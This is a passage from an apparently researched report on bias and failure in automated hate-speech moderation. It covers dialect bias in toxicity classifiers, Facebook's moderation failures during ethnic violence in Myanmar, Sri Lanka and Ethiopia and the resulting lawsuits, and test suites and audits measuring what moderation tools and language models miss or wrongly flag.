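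To see whether this was more than a few odd sentences, Sap and colleagues studied two datasets of tweets that crowd workers had labelled, one with about 25,000 tweets and the other with about 100,000. Neither recorded the tweeters' race, so they used a program that estimates from a tweet's vocabulary how likely it is to be in African American English. Other researchers had built the program by matching the locations of millions of tweets to US census data. In the smaller dataset, the estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive", where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

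They then trained a classifier on each dataset. Of the tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller dataset classified 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in what the study calls white-aligned English. Some of these tweets were hate speech, which had a separate label. But the larger dataset gave a similar result for its label "abusive", at 26.0% for AAE and 4.5% for white-aligned English.

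Overall accuracy on the smaller dataset, however, was higher for AAE tweets (94.3%) than for white-aligned ones (87.5%). Annotators had labelled nearly all the AAE tweets offensive. Fewer than one in eight can have had any other label, so the classifier could get many of those wrong and still score well. A company that checked only accuracy would have concluded that its tool worked better for AAE.

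The pattern also appeared, more weakly, among people whose race was known from a survey. The classifier trained on the smaller dataset gave tweets by black authors an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white authors. Perspective's scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 to 0.45 in the two labelled datasets, but at only about 0.06 in a random sample of tweets. Many tweets in any dialect contain nothing that would raise a toxicity score, so the bias falls mainly on particular words and phrases, and on the people who use them often.

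Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, reached a similar result with five datasets, including one that Davidson and Weber had helped create. They trained the same simple kind of classifier on each dataset, then ran all five classifiers on tweets from users who wrote mostly in black-aligned or mostly in white-aligned language. The table shows the share of tweets that four of the classifiers put in each category.

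| Training data | Category | Black-aligned | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| About 25,000 tweets | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| About 92,000 tweets | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| About 92,000 tweets | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| About 20,000 tweets | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Waseem and Hovy's tweets | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem and Hovy's tweets | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% |

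Only the last row shows the opposite pattern, and that classifier found almost no racism in either group. The racist examples in its training data were mostly anti-Muslim, so it had little chance to learn to recognize racism against black people.

Davidson and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from how tweets are collected and labelled. Researchers often find tweets to label by searching for words from lists of slurs, and some of those words are common in AAE. The smaller dataset therefore contained a lot of AAE, most of it labelled offensive. Nearly half of the annotators for the largest dataset lived in Venezuela, and its creators didn't consider whether these annotators understood English well enough. Even a classifier trained on labels from experts, in this case feminist and anti-racism activists, classified black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

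### Is it the dialect or the subject?

These comparisons may not isolate the effect of dialect, because the two groups of tweets may also differ in subject and tone. If one group contained more insults, even a perfect classifier would flag it more often. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, and that testing this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms.

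Davidson and colleagues responded by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. They did this for a reclaimed form of a slur against black people, spelled with a final "a", and for a common sexist insult. Most of the differences persisted but shrank, and a few reversed. Among tweets with the reclaimed slur, the classifier trained on 25,000 tweets labeled 58% of black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 65% of white-aligned ones.

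This answers the objection only in part. That classifier labelled nearly every tweet containing either word as hateful or offensive, whichever group it came from, so a forum that removed both categories would have treated such tweets almost identically across the two groups. But the reclaimed slur was fifteen times as common in black-aligned tweets. The difference in vocabulary explains some of the gap but doesn't make it fair, because a tool that always flags the slur will silence far more black users, most of whom use it without hostility.

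It also can't explain the whole gap, because the two words appeared in at most 4% of black-aligned tweets. The same classifier flagged 22% of black-aligned tweets and 8% of white-aligned ones as offensive or hateful, so most of the 14-point difference must come from other words. Some of those may be real insults, which Davidson and colleagues concede they can't rule out without reliable labels for both abuse and the author's race. A follow-up, *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020), found that some topics in the largest dataset were both strongly associated with AAE and unusually likely to be labelled "abusive", so the effects of subject and dialect are hard to separate. The evidence that these classifiers penalised harmless AAE is strong, but none of the ratios in the table measures that effect alone.

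### Telling annotators about dialect

Annotators who misread AAE might label it differently if they had more information. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of paid workers. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third also saw the author's likely race. Asked whether an AAE tweet could be offensive to anyone, the workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time with the text alone, 33.1% when told the dialect, and 30.1% when told the likely race.

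The labels clearly depended on what the annotators knew, but the experiment doesn't show that the new labels were more accurate. Workers in the second and third groups also read that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, which came close to telling them what to answer. Sap and colleagues add that some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and about three-quarters of the workers were white. The researchers didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so it is unknown how much of the bias those labels would have removed.

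Jigsaw did not tell Fortune (2019) where Perspective's annotators came from or whether it would adopt such techniques. A representative said that "context really matters" and that the company was paying attention to it when preparing its data.

### Why a tool can't be fair in every way

Even without these biases, a classifier can't treat groups equally by every reasonable standard. For both group A and group B, a tool might catch 80% of the hateful comments that mention the group and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. But 10% of the comments that mention A might be hateful, compared with only 2% of those that mention B.

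| Per 1,000 comments | Mention group A | Mention group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 100 | 20 |
| Hateful and flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Harmless | 900 | 980 |
| Harmless and flagged | 45 | 49 |
| All flagged | 125 | 65 |
| Precision | 64% | 25% |

A harmless comment has the same 5% chance of being flagged whichever group it mentions, so the tool is fair by a standard called equality of odds, on which Dixon and colleagues based part of their test. It is unfair by another standard, because 64% of the flagged comments that mention group A are flagged correctly, compared with only 25% of those that mention group B.

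If B's precision rose to 64% with the same recall, the classifier would flag 9 harmless comments about B instead of 49, a false positive rate of 0.9%. A harmless comment about A would then be more than five times as likely to be flagged as one about B.

The conflict follows from a short formula. The ratio of correct to wrong flags equals

(recall ÷ false positive rate) × (hateful share ÷ harmless share).

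Suppose a tool has the same true positive and false positive rates for comments about two groups, but toxic comments are more common for one group than the other. Its precision, the share of flagged comments that are actually toxic, must then differ between the groups, unless the tool makes no false positives or catches no toxic comments. Real comments do differ in how often they are toxic. In Borkan and colleagues' data, 28% of the comments that mentioned gay or lesbian people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Their AUC measures don't depend on how common toxic comments are, so a tool with equal AUC values for every group can still have very unequal precision.

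Which standard matters more depends on what happens after a post is flagged. If a forum hides flagged posts at once, as HardwareZone does, a higher false positive rate for one group limits what people can say about that group. If moderators check every post before publication, precision matters more because it determines how much of their time goes on harmless posts. Dixon and colleagues describe a case where the bias would even help. If moderators reviewed the highest-scoring comments first, harmless comments containing "gay" would appear on the site sooner than others.

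## Ethnic violence in languages the platforms could not read, 2017 to 2022

Perspective scored comments for toxicity, but in Myanmar, Sri Lanka and Ethiopia the fear was that posts would get people killed. Facebook was the main platform in all three countries, and it had few people who could read its users' languages and little software that could process them. Human rights investigators therefore looked beyond single comments and asked whether the company had done enough to protect whole ethnic groups.

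### Myanmar

The Rohingya are a largely Muslim minority from the west of mostly Buddhist Myanmar. The state has gradually excluded them since the 1960s, and most are effectively stateless. In August 2017, after an armed Rohingya group attacked security posts, the military began "clearance operations". Soldiers killed civilians, burned villages and drove hundreds of thousands of people into Bangladesh. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018) found enough evidence to justify investigating and prosecuting senior officers for genocide.

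According to the mission, both hateful posts and official statements linked the Rohingya to terrorism, hinted that they were illegal immigrants with too many children, and denied that any people called Rohingya existed. The military's commander-in-chief wrote of a "Bengali problem", a term implying that they were migrants from Bengal. The hostility was thus both racist and xenophobic. Some posts contained no insult, such as one telling readers that every citizen had a duty to safeguard "race, religion, cultural identities and national interest".

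Myanmar's military organised much of the anti-Rohingya hate speech on Facebook. For its report *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar studied 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017, a period that began 55 days before the August attacks. After reviewing some 10,000 posts, it concluded that coordinated campaigns had dehumanised the Rohingya and spread false stories about them before and during the crackdown.

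According to The Verge (2018), Facebook launched a version for Myanmar in 2015, added it a year later to Free Basics, a programme of free mobile access to selected sites, and soon had 20 million users there. The UN mission wrote that for most of them "Facebook is the Internet". Yet in 2015 the company reportedly had fewer than five Burmese-speaking moderators, according to The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the U.N. Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018).

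A Facebook post called a human rights defender a Muslim "national traitor" for allegedly cooperating with the UN investigators. Users shared or re-posted it more than 1,000 times, and some commenters called him an animal and urged others to find and kill him. The investigators reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that it broke none of the company's rules. They then wrote to an official Facebook email address and got no answer. Facebook removed the post several weeks later, only after the investigators had gone through a personal contact at the company. Months afterwards they still found at least 16 copies. Meanwhile the man received death threats, and neighbours and taxi drivers told him they had seen his photograph.

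Software alone doesn't explain that failure, because the investigators had told Facebook exactly where the post was. It also shows why removing a single post does little once people have copied it.

In August 2018 Facebook took down the 43 pages that UN investigators later studied. That November it published a human rights assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR, and conceded that it had not done enough to keep people from using its platform to incite violence. TechYes (2018) reported that by then Facebook had 99 native speakers reviewing posts and had removed 64,000 pieces of content. The UN mission had asked for data on how much hate speech was spreading in Myanmar, but Facebook said it could not provide any, so the share that these removals made up is unknown.

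### Sri Lanka

Most Sri Lankans are Sinhalese Buddhists, and about a tenth are Muslim. In early 2018 a rumour spread on Facebook that Muslims were secretly sterilising Sinhalese people by putting pills in their food. In March, after a Sinhalese lorry driver died from a beating by several Muslim men, crowds attacked Muslim homes, shops and mosques around the city of Kandy. Sri Lankan activists had been reporting posts in Sinhala that called for killing Muslims, but Facebook had too few reviewers who could read the language and had left some of the posts online.

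The government declared a state of emergency and blocked Facebook and several messaging services for about a week. Like LowYat.net's deletion of threads in 2015, the block also stopped people from posting corrections. In May 2020 Facebook published the findings of another assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy Article One, and apologised for its platform's part in the harm.

The rumour about pills, like the one about the counterfeit phone, presented an everyday transaction as an attack by one ethnic group on another. To see the danger, a reviewer would have had to know that the rumour was false and how Sinhalese readers would take it.

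### Ethiopia

War broke out in November 2020 between Ethiopia's federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that ruled the northern region of Tigray. Nearly a year earlier, the UN's expert on freedom of expression, David Kaye, had urged social media companies to set up fast channels for Ethiopian civil society groups to report dangerous posts.

Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan chemistry professor in Bahir Dar, a city in the neighbouring Amhara region. In October 2021 Facebook users identified him as Tigrayan, alleged that he had links to the TPLF and called him a "snake" who threatened the Amhara, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026). *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that users also published his university department and home address. Some commenters complained that the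 posts would only warn him, and urged people to act quickly. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead. His son Abrham Meareg says he asked Facebook several times to remove the posts and that the company did nothing (*What could Meta’s US settlement mean around the world*, 2026).

In a city at war with a political party, readers could learn whom to attack and where to find him from an address and a claim that he supported that party, placed next to the word "Tigrayan". Neither detail is hate speech in itself, so a toxicity score for each sentence would have been close to useless here, except perhaps for the sentence containing "snake".

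In 2021 the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed many internal documents. That October, Reuters reported that, according to one of them, the company had no classifier for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, the two most widely spoken languages in Ethiopia. Facebook replied that it had since built classifiers for both. So for at least part of the war, posts in those languages stayed up unless someone complained about them.

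Complaints did not always help either. Facebook had local "trusted partners" who could report posts directly, but Ethiopian partners said the company responded complacently. One recalled its staff saying they were not "arbiters of truth". Gathimba also cites an internal document to argue that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing posts, because removals would have hurt a measure of user engagement on which its business depended. If that is right, better language technology would have solved only part of the problem. However, Gathimba is a critic of the company, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, says it invests heavily in moderation and in partners with local knowledge.

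### Why the posts got through

Training a classifier requires labelled examples, and hardly any existed in these languages. Wulczyn and colleagues' English dataset had required at least 1.15 million judgments. Five Burmese-speaking moderators, each judging 1,000 comments a day, would have needed about 230 working days to make that many, leaving nobody to handle complaints. Facebook could have afforded to hire more people, so the shortage of data reflected its priorities as well as the size of the task. Researchers could not easily fill the gap, and in 2024 Das and colleagues found that a lack of datasets was still holding back work on most languages other than English.

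Burmese was also harder to moderate because its text was encoded in two incompatible ways. Computers store each letter as a number, and most of the world assigns those numbers using a standard called Unicode. Most phones in Myanmar used a font called Zawgyi, which used numbers from the same range but assigned and ordered them differently. One common vowel sign, for example, appears to the left of its consonant. Unicode stores the consonant first, while Zawgyi stores the two in the order they appear. The same word typed on two phones could therefore look identical but be stored as two different sequences. A word filter set up for one encoding would miss the other. Early classifiers, which learned from short runs of letters, would have needed examples in both. The Verge reported that the peculiarities of the language and of Unicode left moderators who did not speak Burmese with very little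 insight into what people were posting.

Platforms could try machine translation, but it was poor. In August 2018 Reuters used Facebook's own translation feature on a Burmese post that called Muslims by a slur and told readers to kill all of them. The feature translated the post into English as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Any tool or moderator relying on that translation would have judged the post harmless. Facebook soon switched the feature off for Burmese.

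Even reviewers who knew the language needed to know how people were using it at the time. The slur in that post also forms part of the Burmese word for chickpeas. Facebook banned the slur and acknowledged in 2017 that it had struggled to enforce the ban correctly, because the word's meaning depended on context. In Ethiopia, a reviewer had to recognise that linking a named person to the TPLF could put that person's life at risk.

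Hiring local speakers brings in this knowledge, but in an ethnic conflict many of them will belong to one of the sides. An Amhara reviewer and a Tigrayan reviewer might honestly disagree about whether a post accuses an armed group or a whole people. A platform can reduce the risk of one-sided decisions by having reviewers from different groups check each other's work, but this takes more reviewers than Facebook had. There is little public evidence of how often reviewers' loyalties swayed their decisions.

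### How much violence the posts caused

Hatred of the Rohingya spread widely on Facebook, the company was slow to remove it, and people reported some of the worst posts without success. This is well documented, but how much of the violence would have happened anyway is disputed.

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) makes the strongest case against the company, arguing that Facebook not only failed to remove hateful posts but also promoted them through the algorithms that choose what each user sees. Amnesty International concluded that this promotion "substantially" increased the risk of mass violence and that Meta owed survivors a remedy. Marzuki Darusman, the chair of the UN mission, had made a similarly strong claim in March 2018, when he said that social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict, according to Time.

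The mission's written report six months later was more careful, calling the role of social media "significant" but saying that the extent to which posts had led to violence still needed a thorough and independent examination. It also contains the best argument for doubting that Facebook was decisive. The military committed most of the crimes, under a single chain of command, using methods of village-burning that it had developed in the 1960s. Soldiers ordered to clear a village did not need Facebook posts to prompt them. TRANSCEND, drawing on a *New York Times* investigation from October 2018, likewise argued that the military's years of covert propaganda on Facebook should complicate the debate about the company's responsibility.

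These two accounts can be reconciled, because propaganda can matter without causing an order to attack. It can, for instance, persuade neighbours to join in or ensure that few people object. The UN mission found that some civilians had acted together with the security forces, but nobody has measured how the public in Myanmar reacted to the propaganda.

The best measurement comes from Germany, where the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees. When anti-refugee posts increased on Facebook, attacks rose more in towns where more people used the platform. The pattern largely disappeared during local internet outages. An outage cuts people off from the posts but doesn't change a town's politics or its number of refugees, so the result is fairly good evidence that the posts contributed to the attacks. But the study covers attacks by private individuals in a peaceful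 country, so its findings can't be applied to an army's campaign.

Amnesty's point about algorithms is even harder to check from outside the platforms. Human Rights Myanmar, a local organisation, tried to measure amplification in 2025 and 2026. After months of monitoring, its researchers dropped the question because the platforms did not give them enough information.

The link is more direct in Meareg Amare's case. The posts named him, revealed where he lived, and attracted calls to act. He was killed within three weeks, but no court has yet examined whether his killers had read the posts.

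Deleting hateful posts can also destroy evidence. When the UN mission inferred that the military had intended genocide, it relied partly on a remark about the "Bengali problem" that the commander-in-chief had made on Facebook. *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (Opinio Juris, 2018) points out that this remark was the only evidence the mission's report expressly set out for two of its findings. Platforms that remove such posts therefore need to keep copies for investigators.

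### The Rohingya lawsuit in the United States

In 2021 a Rohingya woman using the name Jane Doe sued Meta in California for at least 150 billion US dollars on behalf of a class of Rohingya. The plaintiffs, later two women, argued that Facebook was a defective product and that its algorithm had rewarded hateful posts with likes, comments and wider distribution, which encouraged people to write more of them. They also alleged that Facebook had too few competent moderators and that users could post in Burmese but report posts only through an English interface.

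A district court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had missed a two-year deadline. They had sued around three years after Facebook published BSR's assessment (MediaPost, *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*). On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Its opinions, *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (Nelson and Berzon, 2026), rest on Section 230, a 1996 US law that bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users write.

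The plaintiffs had tried to avoid that law by suing over Facebook's design instead of its users' words. The judges replied that matching users with posts is what publishers do, and that the plaintiffs had not alleged that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from others. The plaintiffs also asked the court to apply the law of Myanmar, which has no such immunity, but their expert could not find any case there about a social media company.

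The judges did not decide the merits of the claim most closely tied to language, which concerned the English-only reporting interface. In 2025 the same court had ruled in a case against Twitter that some claims about a platform's reporting tools could fall outside Section 230, and this one might have qualified. But the Rohingya plaintiffs had mentioned the interface only once in their opening brief, and the judges held that they had forfeited the point. The ruling addressed only the law. Because the case ended before trial, the judges took the plaintiffs' allegations as true, and nobody has tested them.

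All three judges also wrote or joined separate opinions saying that their court had read Section 230 too broadly, and they favoured a rehearing by a larger panel. The law professor Goldman (2026) disagrees in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, arguing that choosing which posts to recommend is a central part of publishing. He notes that the case would fail on the missed deadline even without Section 230. Curley (2026), in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, reports that the plaintiffs asked for the rehearing and that Meta opposed it in June. On 1 November, the case was not on the Ninth Circuit's list of such rehearings, *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026).

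Some Rohingya refugees also filed a complaint against Meta in Ireland, where the company has its European headquarters, with help from the group Victim Advocates International. They filed it with a government office that handles grievances against multinational companies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists the complaint in its timeline of the dispute.

### The Ethiopian case in Kenya

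The Kenyan case has got further, mainly because Facebook's reviewers worked in Kenya. On 14 December 2022 Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, petitioned the High Court in Nairobi. Tekle is an Ethiopian legal adviser at Amnesty International. Facebook posts had falsely called him a TPLF agent, and he says he can't safely return home. The petitioners allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the war.

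Meta replied that it is not registered in Kenya, and that Facebook's terms of service require disputes to go to US courts. The judges rejected both arguments. When the petition was filed, the contractor Sama ran a centre in Nairobi that reviewed posts for Facebook, which was enough to give Kenyan courts jurisdiction. Sama stopped the work three months later, in March 2023. The judges also found the issues important enough to send to a larger bench.

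Almost four years after the filing, the court has not heard the main claims. It scheduled a hearing for 12 November 2026, but only on Meta's objection to new evidence that the petitioners want to add. Gathimba writes that the 2022 truce in Tigray has since collapsed, so Ethiopians may again depend on how well Facebook moderates posts in their languages.

The two cases give companies an incentive to limit their legal risk by placing reviewers further from the communities whose languages they read. Meta was open to a suit in Kenya because people there reviewed its posts.

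### Language coverage since then

In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's checks by submitting advertisements, which the company reviews before they run. It submitted eight in Burmese in March, containing hate speech against the Rohingya, and twelve in Amharic in June. Facebook approved all twenty, and the group withdrew them before anyone saw them. The sample is too small to give an error rate, but the examples were extreme, and Facebook had by then spent four years promising to do better in Myanmar. It responded to the March test by saying that it had added Burmese speakers and language technology.

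Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) reports that between August 2025 and July 2026 the group found 232 Facebook posts it judged serious enough to restrict under international law. More than half attacked the Rohingya. Most of the posts dehumanised a group, blamed all its members for crimes or spread invented stories about them, without calling for violence.

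Researchers at Human Rights Myanmar watched each post for a month, then reported those still online and appealed when Facebook rejected a report. More than half of the posts disappeared before the researchers reported them. That is much better than the UN investigators' experience in 2018, although the two samples are not comparable, and some users may have deleted their own posts. The figures also exclude the most dangerous posts, because the researchers reported those immediately.

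Reporting posts to Facebook still achieved little. More than a third of the posts stayed up to the end, so reports and appeals removed at most about one in six. Facebook also rejected reports at strikingly regular intervals. The researchers suspect that the system may have rejected some automatically at a deadline, without anyone reading them, but they can't prove it.

Human Rights Myanmar also found that, by Facebook's own figures, the number of posts it acts on before users report them has fallen sharply since it loosened its rules worldwide in 2025. Eight years after the UN mission asked for a breakdown for Myanmar, the figures still don't include one, so outsiders have to search for hateful posts by hand to learn how well Facebook moderates there.

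## Test suites and audits of what the tools miss and wrongly flag, from 2021

Researchers can check a platform's moderation by searching for hateful posts by hand, or by sending the moderation tool texts whose correct labels they already know. From 2021, researchers wrote large sets of short sentences for the second method, first in English and later in Southeast Asian languages. In 2024, a team based mainly in Berlin used existing collections of posts to test five moderation services that companies sell to websites.

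### How a functional test works

Developers usually report one figure for a classifier's performance on texts they kept out of the training data. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw reported AUC values of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective, which means the tool ranked almost every toxic comment in that test above almost every harmless one. Held-out test texts usually come from the same source as the training data and have the same gaps. A single figure also doesn't show which kinds of comment the tool gets wrong. If one comment in a hundred is counter-speech, a tool can misjudge all of it and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

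For *HateCheck* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues wrote 29 functional tests, each a set of short sentences that checks one ability of a classifier, such as recognising a direct threat or telling a quoted slur from a slur used as an attack. The classifier gets a separate accuracy figure for each test.

Many of the sentences are templates with a gap for a group's name, like those of Dixon and colleagues. The test covers seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Including immigrants makes it useful for xenophobia, since the earlier templates had no general word for outsiders.

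The table follows one insult through four functions. The sentences are based on HateCheck's templates, with small changes to keep the insult the same.

| Function | Sentence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | I hate immigrants. | Hateful |
| Negated attack | I have never hated immigrants. | Harmless |
| Quotation in counter-speech | Statements like "I hate immigrants" are deeply hurtful. | Harmless |
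| Neutral mention | This is the first time an immigrant is nominated. | Harmless |

A filter for words beginning with "hate" would flag the first three. A classifier that had learned to treat "immigrant" as a warning sign might flag all four. If a test set contained 70 attacks and 10 sentences of each other kind, a tool that flagged everything would be 70% accurate overall, which sounds mediocre but usable. Scored by function, it would be 100% accurate on attacks and 0% on everything else.

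Negation can also make a sentence hostile. Another function contains sentences saying that a group is *not* worthy of some ordinary human treatment, so a tool can't simply learn that negation makes a sentence harmless.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective failed fewer of HateCheck's functions than the research models did, but it performed poorly on counter-speech (replies that challenge hate speech), negation and reclaimed slurs. It sometimes wrongly flagged sentences about particular groups, but without a consistent bias against any of them. The research models showed consistent biases, including in sentences about immigrants. Perspective's near-perfect AUC had not revealed its poor performance on counter-speech.

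HateCheck's sentences are mostly blunt. Only one function covers implicit derogation, and none covers dialect. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a tool will handle real posts, which are longer and messier. A bad score is more informative for a buyer, because most people would find these sentences easy to classify.

### From English to Singlish and Tagalog

Multilingual HateCheck (2022) extended the method to ten languages, most of which already had plenty of data. SGHateCheck (2024) adapted it to Singapore, with sentences in Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, the country's colloquial English. One Singlish attack begins "I really cannot tahan", using the Malay word for putting up with something, which may not appear in the training data of a tool trained on American tweets.

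In March 2026, *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, added tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The team started from 655 English templates covering 22 functions. Language models drafted most of the translations, and two native speakers of each language chose among the drafts, corrected them or wrote their own. Local experts read each country's laws to decide which groups to include. Thailand's list includes vulnerable workers, for example, and the lists for the Philippines and Vietnam include people living with HIV.

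Filling templates by program produces some odd sentences. A Vietnamese template saying that the writer would rather die than date a member of some group stops being hate speech when the group is children. Three native speakers therefore judged each of 16,415 sentences, and the team kept 13,579 that all three labelled as intended and none found unnatural or unclear.

The experts found no reclaimed slurs in any of the eight languages, so neither Southeast Asian suite tests for them. Ng and colleagues also kept most sentences in a single language, although they say code-mixing is common in the region and often used to evade moderation. A tool could do well on the Tagalog sentences and still fail on the mixture of Tagalog and English that many Filipinos write. Several of the suites also check whether a tool recognises deliberately misspelt hostile words.

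### What twelve language models got wrong

Ng and colleagues ran both Southeast Asian suites on twelve large language models (LLMs), general text models that can follow instructions in ordinary words. Nine were open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, including several adapted to Southeast Asian languages. The other three were OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and a model from DeepSeek. Each model received a definition of hate speech, a list of protected groups and one sentence to label "Hateful" or "Non-Hateful". All twelve date from June 2024 to January 2025, so the results don't cover the models that platforms can buy now.

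The table gives the lowest, average and highest F1 score among the twelve models in each language, out of 100.

| Language | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 72 | 78 | 88 |
| Indonesian | 65 | 74 | 89 |
| Singlish | 64 | 74 | 83 |
| Malay | 64 | 72 | 86 |
| Thai | 57 | 71 | 80 |
| Mandarin | 62 | 70 | 83 |
| Tamil | 55 | 69 | 86 |
| Tagalog | 54 | 67 | 83 |

The best model in every language was o3-mini. Average scores were lowest in Tagalog, where the worst model was Pangea, an open model not trained on Tagalog. Scores varied more between models than between languages. The best and worst models were at least 15 points apart in every language, while the language averages differed by at most 11 points.

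The results by function look very different from the Singlish row, which alone might make o3-mini seem a reasonable choice to a forum operator in Singapore. The next table shows the share of Singlish sentences that each of the three larger companies' models labelled correctly, by function.

| Function | Correct label | o3-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | Hateful | 99% | 98% | 84% |
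| Implicit derogation | Hateful | 98% | 97% | 81% |
| Negated hateful statement | Harmless | 86% | 73% | 87% |
| Neutral mention of a group | Harmless | 65% | 74% | 97% |
| Counter-speech that quotes the hate | Harmless | 12% | 1% | 10% |
| Counter-speech that refers to the hate | Harmless | 17% | 11% | 40% |

None of the twelve models correctly classified more than 15% of the Singlish sentences that quote hate speech in order to condemn it. Random guessing would have got about 50% right, so the models were consistently treating the quotation as the writer's own view. Accuracy was lowest for counter-speech by a wide margin, although the paper's abstract names slang as the hardest part of the test.

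The same weakness appeared in other languages. On counter-speech that quotes the hate, o3-mini was right 14% of the time in Tagalog, 15% in Vietnamese, 17% in Malay, 32% in Thai and 39% in Mandarin. Some models did better, partly because they flagged less overall. In Tagalog, Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, got 68% of these sentences right but recognised only 63% of direct threats, compared with 97% for o3-mini. DeepSeek's model shows a similar pattern in the Singlish table.

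The high scores for implicit derogation don't necessarily show that the tools can detect subtle abuse. That function includes sentences in which the writer would rather die than wake up as a member of the group, which most readers would recognize as hostile even though they contain no slur.

For some functions, the suites contain too few sentences to support any conclusion. The Singlish suite has 12 annotated sentences with slurs, and no language except Thai has more than 28. Harmless swearing has 10 sentences in every language except Tamil. Insults aimed at objects, at individuals and at groups the law doesn't protect, such as artists, each have roughly the same number. If a tool gets 9 of 10 sentences right, its true accuracy on that kind of sentence could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

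The models' instructions also listed country of origin among the protected groups for the four Singaporean languages but not for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, although those four lists did include ethnicity. A model that followed the Thai instructions literally would have had a reason not to flag a sentence against foreigners in general, so the results for the two sets of languages are not fully comparable on xenophobia.

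Ng and colleagues then trained the nine open models further on labelled social media posts. On average, this helped most in Tagalog and Tamil and hurt most in Mandarin. The F1 score of Google's open model Gemma rose from 74 to 86 in Singlish but fell from 77 to 65 in Mandarin. Several models got better at classifying counter-speech, though many still got fewer than half of those sentences right. Some of these results are probably due to the training data. In place of Singlish posts, the training used English-language ones from two older datasets, including Waseem and Hovy's, in which nine users had written all the racist tweets.

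Template sentences are stiff, so the team also had a language model write 19,802 looser ones. On these, o3-mini's F1 score fell from 89 to 82 in Indonesian and from 83 to 75 in Tagalog. Native speakers found only 72% of a sample of 400 satisfactory, so faulty sentences may account for part of the drop.

### An audit of five commercial services

Test suites use sentences designed to be difficult, whereas *Lost in Moderation*, an audit by Hartmann and colleagues, mostly used texts that people had written for other reasons. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They ran the two main experiments twice, a few months apart, and got consistent results.

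The texts came from four English datasets:

- Civil Comments, the news-site comments that Jigsaw published, which are fairly long and often openly abusive
- HateXplain, short posts with mostly explicit hate speech
- the Social Bias Inference Corpus, or SBIC, which concentrates on stereotypes and implicit hate
- ToxiGen, also mostly implicit, in which a language model wrote many of the texts

The first number in each cell of the table is the share of hateful texts that the service missed, and the second is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flagged. The published accuracy for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen doesn't match its published error rates, which is why that cell is empty.

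| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 75% / 1% | 55% / 22% | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% |
| Amazon | 52% / 7% | 25% / 13% | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% |
| Google | 36% / 39% | 22% / 50% | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% |
| Microsoft | 64% / 16% | 42% / 32% | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% |
| OpenAI | – | 53% / 9% | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% |

Perspective's results on ToxiGen are the most lopsided. It missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Much of this is probably due to the threshold for flagging a text. Perspective's AUC was 0.83, so it usually scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones, but most of the hateful texts still scored too low to be flagged. A lower threshold would catch many more of them. Changing the threshold would help Google's service less, because its AUC was only 0.65.

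Perspective's AUC on Civil Comments was 0.97, in line with the figures from Jigsaw, its developer. It was much lower on the three datasets that Jigsaw had not published. A customer who relied on Jigsaw's test would have greatly overestimated how well Perspective works on a forum where members insinuate more often than they insult.

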